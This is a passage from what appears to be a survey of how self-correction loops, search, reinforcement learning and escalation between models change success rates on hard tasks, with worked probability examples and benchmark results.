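Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, so solving the task takes an average of 10,240 step-attempts. A loop that checks each step and starts over after any error needs 2,046 on average, about a fifth as many. If the loop keeps the finished steps and redoes only the failed one, the average falls to 20, about a hundredth of that.

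The model is no better at any single step than before. The loop still resamples, but one step at a time, so a step that rarely succeeds requires much less extra sampling. If one of the ten steps goes right only 1% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 51,200 tries, while the loop needs about 118 attempts at individual steps. If that step has a success probability of zero, both methods fail.

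The example assumes that the task divides into steps, that the checks are informative, and that a retry leaves correct work unchanged. Small weaknesses in the checks compound across steps. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong steps, the formula from the last section implies that 91% of accepted steps are right, and all ten are right only 39% of the time. A correct step can also lead to a dead end, so the loop has to be able to return to an earlier step.

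### Olympiad proofs

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies a loop of this kind to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition that requires full proofs.

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. Under a different prompt, the model acts as a verifier and lists errors and gaps.
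4. An optional review removes mistaken objections from the list.
5. The model revises the solution, which goes back to the verifier.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times out of five, and gives up if serious errors persist.

The loop solved five of the six problems with each of three models. In a separate evaluation by the group MathArena, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its own best one. GPT-5 scored highest, at 38.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.6% and Grok-4 at 21.4%.

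The gap is large, but it may not be due to feedback alone. Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure where necessary, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. The baseline also relied on the model to select its best proof from 32 solutions, so some of those it rejected may have been correct.

Part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning tokens that later calls provide. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, which Huang and Yang say is too few for a typical Olympiad problem, and its first call almost always used them all. Each of 32 fresh attempts has the same limit, whereas a second call can continue the work of the first. This preserves partial progress, as in the ten-step example, and would help even if the verifier found nothing.

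The result still differs from those of the small models in an earlier section, which lost accuracy when they reviewed their own answers. Huang and Yang had the impression that the verifier seldom missed a serious error, but they did not measure this. MathArena also ran the loop on a 2025 university competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% without. The models could evidently use many calls to produce proofs that they could not reliably produce in one.

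### Searching for better programs

On some tasks every attempt gets a score, so a search can keep small improvements. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs, asks language models to change them, scores the results, and uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. The models get no training on the problem.

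*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) tested how the number of parallel threads and the choice of model affect AlphaEvolve's performance on one mathematics problem. With more threads, AlphaEvolve found good constructions sooner but used more computation in total. With a more capable model, it often reached better scores in fewer steps. Neither test shows how much the search gains from building on earlier programs rather than writing many separate ones. Outsiders can't easily measure this because, according to *TurboEvolve* (2026), no public implementation of AlphaEvolve allows reruns at matched cost.

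The best evidence comes from open systems. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) compared several searches on the 40 problems of ALE-Bench. The problems come from programming contests where entries compete for the highest score on tasks such as planning a patrol route for a camera car. Every search used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, or about four dollars, which also covered calls that did not produce a program.

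| Search method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent programs, best one kept | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, which keeps an archive of programs | 27 | 1,402 |
| AIDE, a tree search that expands the best program | 47 | 1,429 |
| One long refinement chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| Short refinement chains, each from a fresh start | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve, short chains mostly from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

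Short refinement chains scored 133 points higher than independently generated programs while testing little more than half as many programs. Both methods used the same model, budget and test cases, so this is unusually clean evidence that refinement can beat resampling. But an ordinary program already earns some points on these tasks, so the result doesn't show that refinement solves tasks that a model otherwise always fails.

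Starting new chains from the best program so far added no reliable gain. Keeping progress for six rounds seems to have been enough, and the fresh starts may have prevented the anchoring described earlier. The archive used too many tokens for this budget, with earlier programs taking up almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt. Xu and colleagues tested their own port of ShinkaEvolve and found that it also gained less from each program. Even with twice the tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve.

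An archive may help in longer searches. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that always building on the best program gave fast early gains and then stalled, while choosing among many earlier programs kept improving results. Rejecting near copies of existing programs also helped. Twenty-seven programs may be too few for these advantages to appear.

Xu and colleagues also varied the feedback. When it included the result and error message for each test case, the model fully repaired a partly failing program on its next turn 52% of the time, compared with 36% without these details. But final scores did not reliably differ, so the search could make up for poorer feedback at this budget.

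### When one repair exposes the next failure

A self-correction loop can fix one fault in a program without raising the success rate. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for simulated robots and revise them twice after reports of what went wrong. One task was to hang a wrench on a hook, and DeepSeek V4's success rate was 0% both before and after the revisions. In 70% of its initial failures, the program had not found the wrench or the hook in the camera images. After two revisions, the motion planner rejected the program's grasp or path in every failure.

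A score that counts only finished tasks would show no progress here, even though the loop had overcome the first obstacle. The next obstacle was also solvable, since Claude Opus 5 at its "high" reasoning setting rose from 25% to 97% on the same task. Across all the models and tasks, failures came later in the task. The share caused by poor perception fell from 11% to 7%, while the share caused by misplacing the object rose from 31% to 39%.

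The models differed far more in their ability to use feedback than in their first attempts. Opus 5 at its highest setting, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra all started with overall success rates of 43% to 45%. After two revisions, they reached 74%, 64%, 46% and 48%, respectively. These figures have no blind-resampling baseline, and each records the best result so far, so further revisions can't lower it. On two of the five tasks, a program usually worked on every layout or on none, so a lucky rewrite could raise the score a lot.

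Comparing two kinds of feedback report helps clarify what makes a check informative. When Opus 5 received a report only on how each run ended, its programs succeeded on 7% of the wrench layouts. It kept editing the final reach, but the mistake was in an earlier estimate of where the wrench's ring was. A report on each stage of the program showed that the estimate was wrong, and success rose to 90%. On a task where the robot drops syringes through a hole in a box, the report on only the ending did better, with 90% success against 50% for the stage-by-stage report. Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that a syringe lying across the opening already shows what went wrong.

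*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a much longer experiment, in which coding agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra revised a simulated robot's software for 123 rounds. The robot had to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. Many revisions passed their own tests, but the robot never completed the task.

Wang explains the lack of progress with a short formula. The chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If a revision raises the chance for step j by Δpⱼ, the chance of completing the whole task rises by

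(chance of reaching step j) × Δpⱼ × (chance of completing all later steps).

The chance of reaching a step also limits how often the loop can test it. In the ten-step example, one complete run in 512 reaches the tenth step, so 1,000 runs would test a new version of that step about twice. Learning therefore concentrates on the first step that usually fails. In Wang's experiment, more than half of the fridge runs failed at the first step and almost none reached the fifth. Nearly all the accepted revisions changed perception. One revision clearly improved the robot's grasp in new scenes, but the next five rounds produced no successes on any task.

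The loop kept its improved software, but each run began again at the first step. Wang proposes starting some test runs partway through the task by resetting the simulator, which would give the loop more practice on later steps. The experiment did not test this.

The main obstacle was finding "the top shelf". The robot's vision models could find shelves but not identify the top one. The agent eventually wrote about 3,000 lines of code around those models, with 33 adjustable thresholds, but the code worked for some viewpoints and not others. Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, found the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried.

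So the step was nearly impossible with the vision models the robot was using and easy with another kind of model. More rounds of the same loop could not overcome the limits of the original models. *Kintsugi* (2026) reports a similar case in which a door-opening task still had at most two successes in 20 attempts after 38 edits. The program chose sensible subgoals, but the available controls could not produce the required movement.

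### How training uses successes and failures

Search does not change the model, so the next task of the same kind is just as hard. Training can make the difficult steps more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many problems, a checker grades the answers, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The group-based method mentioned in an earlier section is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each attempt gets an advantage, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages it:

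Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε),

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts is right, it has an advantage of about 2.65, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.38. The rare success gets a strong push.

If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, which is why such groups teach the model nothing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers:

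1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% when the success rate per attempt, p, is 0.5, but 7.7% at p = 0.01 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. For small p, the chance is roughly Gp, where G is the number of attempts. Bimodal difficulty therefore limits both this kind of training and retries, because hard tasks hardly ever produce the success that both depend on.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, describes an extreme case in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. There was no bug, and the remedy was to use an easier task and to check before training that groups contained mixed results.

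### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Training can make a model succeed more often on tasks it already sometimes solves without enabling it to solve new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

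A trained model can outperform its base model with one attempt per task but fall behind with many. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Training raises this to 90% on 60% of the tasks and lowers it to 0.1% on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 54% of tasks on average and the base model solves 10%. With eight attempts they are nearly level, at 60% and 57%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves 99.9% and the trained model solves 62%.

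Yue and colleagues found this kind of shift in the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva. After training, more problems had success rates near 1, fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had a rate of exactly zero, so difficulty had become more bimodal. In one training setup that they followed for longer, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. A model trained in this way is better on its first attempt, but we should expect its remaining failures to be harder to fix by retrying.

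A base model might guess some answers correctly if it has hundreds of attempts. For this reason, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating pass@k as a perfect measure of reasoning, especially when there are few possible answers. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for problems that the models rarely solved. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They found the same crossing on programming problems, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

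This is good evidence against the general claim that reinforcement learning extends the frontier, at least for the models and fairly short training runs available in early 2025. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't do so, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration or several rounds of interaction might change the result.

The best-known early reply was ProRL, also from 2025. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises ProRL as extending a model's abilities on puzzles where the base model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles built from letters. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the wider question was still open in October 2026.

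Some of the later evidence on both sides is weaker than it looks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed at temperature 0 before training and solved afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but 23.5% of its individual samples were correct, so most of these problems were not near the limit of what it could solve. In the same study, much of the gain from short training came from better formatting. Training for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient grading, which may partly reflect better reasoning.

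*KARL* (2026) reports that training an agent to search for information does more than sharpen its existing abilities. After three rounds of training, an agent built on GLM 4.5 Air scored higher with two attempts than the untrained model did with sixteen. That is a large improvement when only a few attempts are possible. But Yue and colleagues' base models usually needed more than sixteen attempts to overtake the trained ones, so the result doesn't rule out that the untrained model would overtake the agent with more attempts.

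*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) reports the most direct test on agents. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions need two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table shows how many of 100 questions each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts.

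| Type of question | Base agent | After reinforcement learning | After training on expert examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the last row reflects only five questions gained and one lost. If training had no effect on which questions were solvable, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Even in mathematics, which the training did not include, each agent solved three questions that the other did not. A question with a success probability of 0.01 also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

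The contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation is stronger. Of two agents trained on the same 200 questions, the one trained by reinforcement learning solved nine of the hardest questions that the imitating agent missed, and the reverse happened only once. Training on demonstrations evidently doesn't always help a model solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

### Training on tasks with no successes

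The evidence that training can extend what a model can solve is stronger for tasks where the base model never succeeds. Sun and colleagues used a puzzle based on an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for it, so the model could not have seen solutions. Qwen3-4B failed all 12,800 attempts (128 on each of 100 test puzzles), so its average success probability was probably below about 0.02%.

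The model learned nothing when rewarded only for complete solutions, so Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions only slightly, to less than 1%. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The number of attempts helps explain the long delay. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all. At a success rate of only 0.1%, more than half of the steps would include at least one complete solution, and GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes. Partial credit was therefore needed only until the model produced its first complete solutions.

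This is hard to explain as sharpening in any practical sense, since the model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving all the test puzzles. It may always have had a tiny chance of writing a correct program. But the idea of a fixed frontier is useful only if we can use it to predict what training can't reach, and here the model learned to solve the whole set. However, the puzzles all came from one family, and the model practised on 742 others like them. In tests on a different family, simulations of bouncing balls, skills carried over well to harder and combined versions but poorly to problems that needed a new kind of solution.

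Partial credit helps only if the model sometimes earns it. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a list of connections that formed a star with ten branches of ten points each, and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. The model never succeeded, even after training with each of four methods. Two of the methods give partial credit by completing the solution several times from each step to estimate that step's value. If no completion succeeds, every step gets an estimated value of zero.

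Mixing in an equal number of smaller stars, with five branches of five points, solved the problem without any change to the training method. A model trained only on the smaller stars solved about 65% of the large ones. Stars with two branches of five points did not help, because the model learned to try two branches and stop. Stars with five branches of two points did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a connection. The easier task has to require the same skill as the harder one, in this case trying a branch and turning back.

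Another way to get a first success is to begin partway through the task. In the ten-step example, a run that begins after the ninth step succeeds half the time, so nearly every group of eight runs contains both successes and failures. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, did this with agents that call software tools. They replayed the opening of a successful run and let the agent finish it, moving the starting point as training went on. Under one fixed rule for moving the starting point, starting near the end worked better than starting further back for all three model sizes. In the final tests, the agents worked without a replayed opening.

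Hints can have a similar effect. *MENTOR* (2026) adds a checked hint to any problem on which every attempt has failed, so that a few attempts might succeed. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds hints only when a group has no successes, and the model gets no hints after training. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes the instruction to match what the robot did. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there, the run becomes a successful example of moving the tape.

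A stronger form of help is a worked solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they gave a model up to 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it had not quite solved in 256. A teacher model wrote structured solutions to these problems, and the researchers trained the model on these solutions before a round of ordinary GRPO.

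This raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding. The limit on what the models could solve in the same number of attempts therefore wasn't fixed, but some of the gain came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions, also raised the small model's success rate at every number of attempts they tested. Cai and colleagues needed only 20 such problems per round, chosen because they were close to what the model could already solve.

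## When is another model a better next attempt?

Most users can't retrain a model that has just failed a task, but they can often hand the task to a different one. After each failure they can retry with the same model, escalate to another or give up. The best choice depends on what the next attempt costs and how likely it is to succeed.

### Cost per success

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the cost per success as the cost of one attempt divided by its success rate. An attempt that costs $2 and works 20% of the time costs $10 per success, and the figure is infinite if the model never solves the task. After a failure, the relevant success rate is the rate on tasks where an earlier attempt has failed.

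Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per attempt and a strong one costs 8. After one failure, the cheap model succeeds 10% of the time, so its average cost per success is 10. The strong model succeeds 70% of the time, at an average cost of 11.4 per success, so retrying the cheap model is the better choice. If the cheap model's success rate falls to 5% after a second failure, its cost per success rises to 20, and switching to the strong model is better.

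The reason this works is that the order of two attempts affects their cost but not the share of tasks they solve. Trying the cheap model before the strong one costs 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 on average, and the reverse order costs 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 8.3. In general, if model A costs a and succeeds with probability p, and model B costs b and succeeds with probability q, A should go first when

a + (1 − p)b < b + (1 − q)a,

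which simplifies to a/p < b/q.

The same ratio can be used to decide when to give up. If a solved task is worth V, another attempt is worthwhile only if its cost per success is below V. In the example, after the cheaper model has failed twice, a user who values the solution at 15 should switch to the more expensive model, and one who values it at 11 should stop.

### What later retries cost

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculated these costs for GPT-5 on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, using four recorded runs per issue in one scaffold, OpenHands. Huang averaged over the possible orders of the runs to estimate what a loop would spend if it retried blindly and stopped at the first success. The success rates in the table follow from the published totals.

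| Attempt | Issues solved so far | Success rate on this attempt | Cost per added success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.7% | 60% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 16% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 7% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 5% | $10.14 |

The first attempt cost about 42 cents and each later one about 48 cents, so nearly all of the increase in cost per success comes from the falling success rate. After four attempts, the average cost per solved issue is only $1.32, but the last few successes cost much more. A team that values each fix at $5 should stop after two attempts, even though the average stays far below $5.

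Based on these figures, a model that costs five times as much per attempt, about $2.40, would be a better third attempt if it solved more than 35% of the issues left after two failures, and a better fourth attempt if it solved more than 24% of those left after three.

On another benchmark, in which four agents handled airline and telecom customer service, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the average cost per success by only 24%, compared with 90% for GPT-5 here.

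### When models find the same tasks hard

The cheap-and-strong example assumed that the strong model still succeeds 70% of the time after a second cheap failure. But if both models find the same tasks hard, each cheap failure makes it more likely that the task is hard for the strong model too. The lemma for a model's own retries, from an earlier section, extends to two models if covariance replaces variance:

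chance that B succeeds after A fails = E[p_B] − Cov(p_A, p_B) / E[1 − p_A].

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks. If it is zero, A's failure gives no information about whether B will succeed.

Cui and colleagues give an example where ignoring this leads to a bad decision. In it, 70% of tasks are easy and 30% are hard. The cheap model solves 90% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, while the strong model solves 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. A solved task is worth 1, a cheap attempt costs 0.12, and a strong attempt costs 0.48. The plan may include up to two cheap attempts and one strong one.

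On a new task, the strong model succeeds 75.5% of the time at a cost per success of 0.64, so it looks worthwhile. But after the cheap model has failed twice, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard. The strong model then succeeds only 32% of the time, and its cost per success rises to 1.52, more than the solution is worth. A rule that lowers only the estimated success rate of the cheap model after these failures would still switch to the strong model, for an average net value of 0.514 per task, compared with 0.560 for stopping after two cheap attempts.

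Updating every model's rate after each failure fixes this case but not others, because the rule still considers only the next attempt. Suppose models B and C each solve a different half of the tasks, while model A solves 52%, spread evenly over both halves. All attempts cost the same. Model A has the lowest cost per success, so it goes first under the rule, followed by B on 48% of tasks and C on 24%, for an average of 1.72 attempts per task. Trying B and then C also solves every task, but takes an average of 1.5 attempts.

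### Planning several attempts ahead

RetryRoute, the routing system that Cui and colleagues built, avoids this problem by planning the whole sequence. It records the state s, a list of how many times each model has failed the current task, and solves a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max(0, maxₐ [−λcₐ + p(a | s) + (1 − p(a | s)) V(s + eₐ)]).

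Here cₐ is the cost of an attempt by model a, λ converts cost into the same units as a success, and p(a | s) is the chance that model a succeeds after the failures in s. The term s + eₐ adds one more failure by model a to s. Giving up is worth 0. An attempt by model a is worth its chance of success, minus its converted cost, plus its chance of failure times the value of continuing from s + eₐ. The planner considers only models that have not reached their attempt limits.

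In the example with easy and hard tasks, the calculation works backward. After two failures with the cheap model, an attempt with the strong model is worth 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16, so it is better to stop, which is worth 0. After one failure, another attempt with the cheap model is worth 0.22 − 0.12, or about 0.10. At the start, an attempt with the cheap model is therefore worth 0.645 − 0.12 + 0.355 × 0.10, which gives the 0.560 above.

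RetryRoute estimates p(a | s) by counting how often model a succeeded on logged tasks with the same earlier failures. With three models and limits of eight, two and two attempts, there are only 81 states, and the planner solves the equation in less than a millisecond.

The tests used the image-editing models described earlier, so the gains may differ for language models. On one benchmark, an attempt takes about 16 seconds with the fast model FLUX.2 [klein], including the judge's check, and about 50 with a slower Qwen model. On tasks the fast model has failed once, its next attempt succeeds 14% of the time, which works out to 110 seconds per success. The slower model's success rate drops from 73% to 44% on these tasks, or 114 seconds per success. The two options are almost equal after one failure, but a third attempt by the fast model would take about twice as long per success, so it makes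 sense to switch to the slower model after the first or second failure.

Cui and colleagues compared RetryRoute with eleven earlier methods, including retrying one model, choosing a model at the start, and fixed-order cascades. They ran eight groups of tests, each with a set of models and a benchmark. With a budget of about one slow attempt per request, RetryRoute beat the strongest earlier method by 2.8 percentage points on average and never did worse. The table shows success rates on the English version of that benchmark for two sets of models.

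| Method | First set of models | Second set of models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries by one model | 81.7% | 74.0% |
| Strongest earlier method | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Same planner, first-attempt rates only | 85.4% | 86.3% |
| Fixed sequence chosen on training data | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| RetryRoute | 88.8% | 85.6% |

The third row is a control that plans the same way as RetryRoute but ignores what earlier failures imply about the next attempt. It did reliably worse than RetryRoute in four of the five groups that used the first set of models. With the second set, it matched or slightly beat RetryRoute in all three groups, so accounting for failures did not help in every group.

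A fixed sequence, such as three attempts by the fast model followed by a slower model, came within one point of RetryRoute in every group. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a sensible mix of retries and escalation, which doesn't require a planner. Choosing the first model separately for each type of edit added only about one point, because the same fast model had the lowest cost per success in all 11 categories.

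The planner helped more when the servers were busy, because it accounts for waiting time. In a test on three graphics cards, it completed 86% of requests successfully within five minutes, compared with 77% for the fixed sequence, which sent too many requests to the slower model. A simple rule that used the fast model whenever the slower model's queue was too long reached 85%, but it needed tuning for each level of traffic.

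### A larger model after a failed program

*Resample or Reroute?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026), which Cui and colleagues cite, studies the same choice in code generation. Chen had two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, each write ten programs per problem for 152 Python problems from MBPP+. When a program by the smaller model failed the basic tests, another attempt by the same model was correct about 22% of the time, and an attempt by the larger model about 37%.

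These rates follow from the published result, a gap of 2.9 percentage points averaged over all attempts, including those that passed (95% interval 0.9 to 5.2). Chen planned the comparison in advance, but as a secondary test with limited statistical power.

The two models were almost equally accurate over all the problems, at 68.4% and 68.6%. The larger model's advantage after a rejection therefore came from failing on different problems rather than from being better in general. But if cost is proportional to model size, escalating to the larger model costs 5.4 per success, compared with 4.5 for another attempt by the smaller one.

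### A slower mode of the same model

Escalation can also mean retrying with the same model in a different mode. In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a workstation, first in a fast mode and then, if that failed, with reasoning switched on. The test set was Aider Polyglot, which has 225 programming exercises in six languages. Every retry included the failing test output, and the temperature was 0 throughout.

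As a baseline, the model made up to ten fast attempts at each exercise and solved 205.

| Fast attempt | Unsolved before it | Solved | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 225 | 90 | 40% |
| 2 | 135 | 83 | 61% |
| 3 | 52 | 23 | 44% |
| 4 | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 5 to 10 | 27 | 7 | 26% in total |

Blind resampling alone can't explain the rise from 40% to 61%, so the first test output must have helped, possibly by showing what the exercises required as well as what was wrong with the code. The rate also rose in all fourteen other runs that began with two fast attempts, from 36–40% to 54–68%.

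The drop to 7% on the fourth attempt is partly bad luck. In the eight other runs that included a fourth fast attempt, that attempt's success rate was 13% to 36%. Still, six more fast attempts in the baseline solved only 7 of the 27 remaining exercises. Switching to reasoning after four fast attempts did much better, as the next table shows. Every schedule except the baseline ran more than once.

| Schedule | Exercises solved | Total time |
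| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten fast attempts | 205 | 2 h 7 min |
| Four fast, four with reasoning | 216, 215, 217 | 2 h 17 min to 2 h 44 min |
| Same, with a new conversation for reasoning | 222, 219 | About 3 h 25 min |
| Four fast, two with reasoning, two by DeepSeek | 219, 219 | About 3 h 30 min |

Every escalation run solved 215 to 222 exercises, including those that switched after two or three fast attempts. Switching earlier gave no clear gain and took longer, because more exercises reached the slow attempts. An earlier run that had different settings and used reasoning from the start solved 86% of exercises within two attempts but took over 14 hours.

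Switching to the second model, a compressed version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, showed no clear benefit beyond that of starting a new conversation. In its two runs, DeepSeek solved 7 of the 19 exercises that reached it, while Qwen solved 3 of 30 on the corresponding attempts when it continued in the same conversation. But DeepSeek also started in a new conversation. When Qwen had a new conversation for its reasoning attempts, it solved 4 of 13 at that stage, so the new conversation could account for much of DeepSeek's apparent advantage, which would fit with the anchoring described in an earlier section.

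Hudes chose when to switch modes after seeing results on the same 225 exercises, so the schedules might do worse on new ones. The baseline ran only once, but three other ten-attempt runs with slightly different settings solved 201, 202 and 204, which suggests that the baseline's 205 was not unusually low. Differences between the escalation schedules are less certain, because two runs with identical settings solved 216 and 215 exercises but had different outcomes on nine.

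### How much do failures overlap?

A model of equal ability is a useful next attempt only if it tends to fail on different tasks. Suppose two attempts each succeed with average probability μ, and their right-or-wrong outcomes have correlation ρ. The chance that the second attempt succeeds after the first fails is

μ(1 − ρ).

For two attempts by the same model, 1 − ρ is the luck share from earlier sections. Switching to an equally accurate model therefore helps when its attempts correlate less with the first model's attempts than the first model's attempts correlate with each other.

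*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) reports that the correlation in whether answers were correct was 0.80 between samples from one model but only 0.42 between six models with accuracies of 74% to 87%. At these correlations, if two models were each right 80% of the time, retrying the same model would succeed after 16% of failures, while switching to the other would succeed after 46%. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the correlation between similarly accurate models was 0.59, which would reduce the success rate of switching to 33%.

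Leading coding agents may fail on the same issues more often. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified between 2023 and 2025. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 issues, and both solved 378 of the same issues. If either agent handed its 104 failures to the other, the other would solve 18 of them (17%).

That is about the same as the 16% GPT-5 achieved with a blind retry in Huang's data. The agents differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that switching between equally strong agents may help little more than resampling the same one. The other nine agents in the top ten together solved 53 of one leader's 104 failures, but that took nine more attempts per issue.

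Liu and colleagues also found that weaker agents tended to solve a subset of the issues that stronger ones solved. For a typical pair near the top, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the issues that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected if their successes were unrelated. Switching to a stronger model therefore makes more sense than switching to an equal or weaker one, though some of these agents may have been built on the same model.

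There is evidence that smaller models overlap less in the problems they solve. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, ran four open models in five scaffolds on 413 software issues. The best of the 20 model-scaffold combinations solved 102 issues, and all 20 together solved 199. Each model solved between 4 and 16 issues that no other model solved in any scaffold.

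Similarly, *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) found that ten open models together solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. Neither study compares the group with an equal number of attempts by its best model, so some of the gain could come from extra attempts rather than different abilities.

In one of Zarzycki's comparisons, the same Qwen model solved 100 of 411 issues in one scaffold and 101 in another, but only 63 in both. The second scaffold therefore solved 12% of the first one's failures, about half its overall rate of 25%. According to estimates in earlier sections, blind retries by some models also succeed about half as often as first attempts, so resampling alone might produce the same apparent difference between scaffolds.

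The scaffold can also change which model is stronger. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, Nemotron solved 88 issues and Qwen solved 62, but in SWE-agent, Nemotron solved 79 and Qwen solved 101. A service that escalates from one model to another needs to test both in the scaffold it will use.

For a larger pool, pairwise correlations don't reveal how many tasks every model fails. Suppose three models each fail half of all tasks, and each pair's failures are uncorrelated. All three could fail together on 25% of tasks, or on none. The share that every model fails sets the limit on what escalation within the pool can achieve, and Josef Chen measured it directly:

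| Tasks | Models | Best single model | At least one model right | Every model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

The best model failed 11 of the 63 programming problems (17.5%), and for five of those, none of the other 17 models had a correct answer either. That share, almost half, is uncertain because the set is so small.

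The 0% for GPQA is partly due to guessing, since at least one of 52 models is likely to pick the right option out of four. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that every model got wrong.

When one model fails, a model from a different developer should be a better next attempt than one from the same developer, though perhaps only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. In one of Josef Chen's comparisons, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families, so models from different families still shared many failures.

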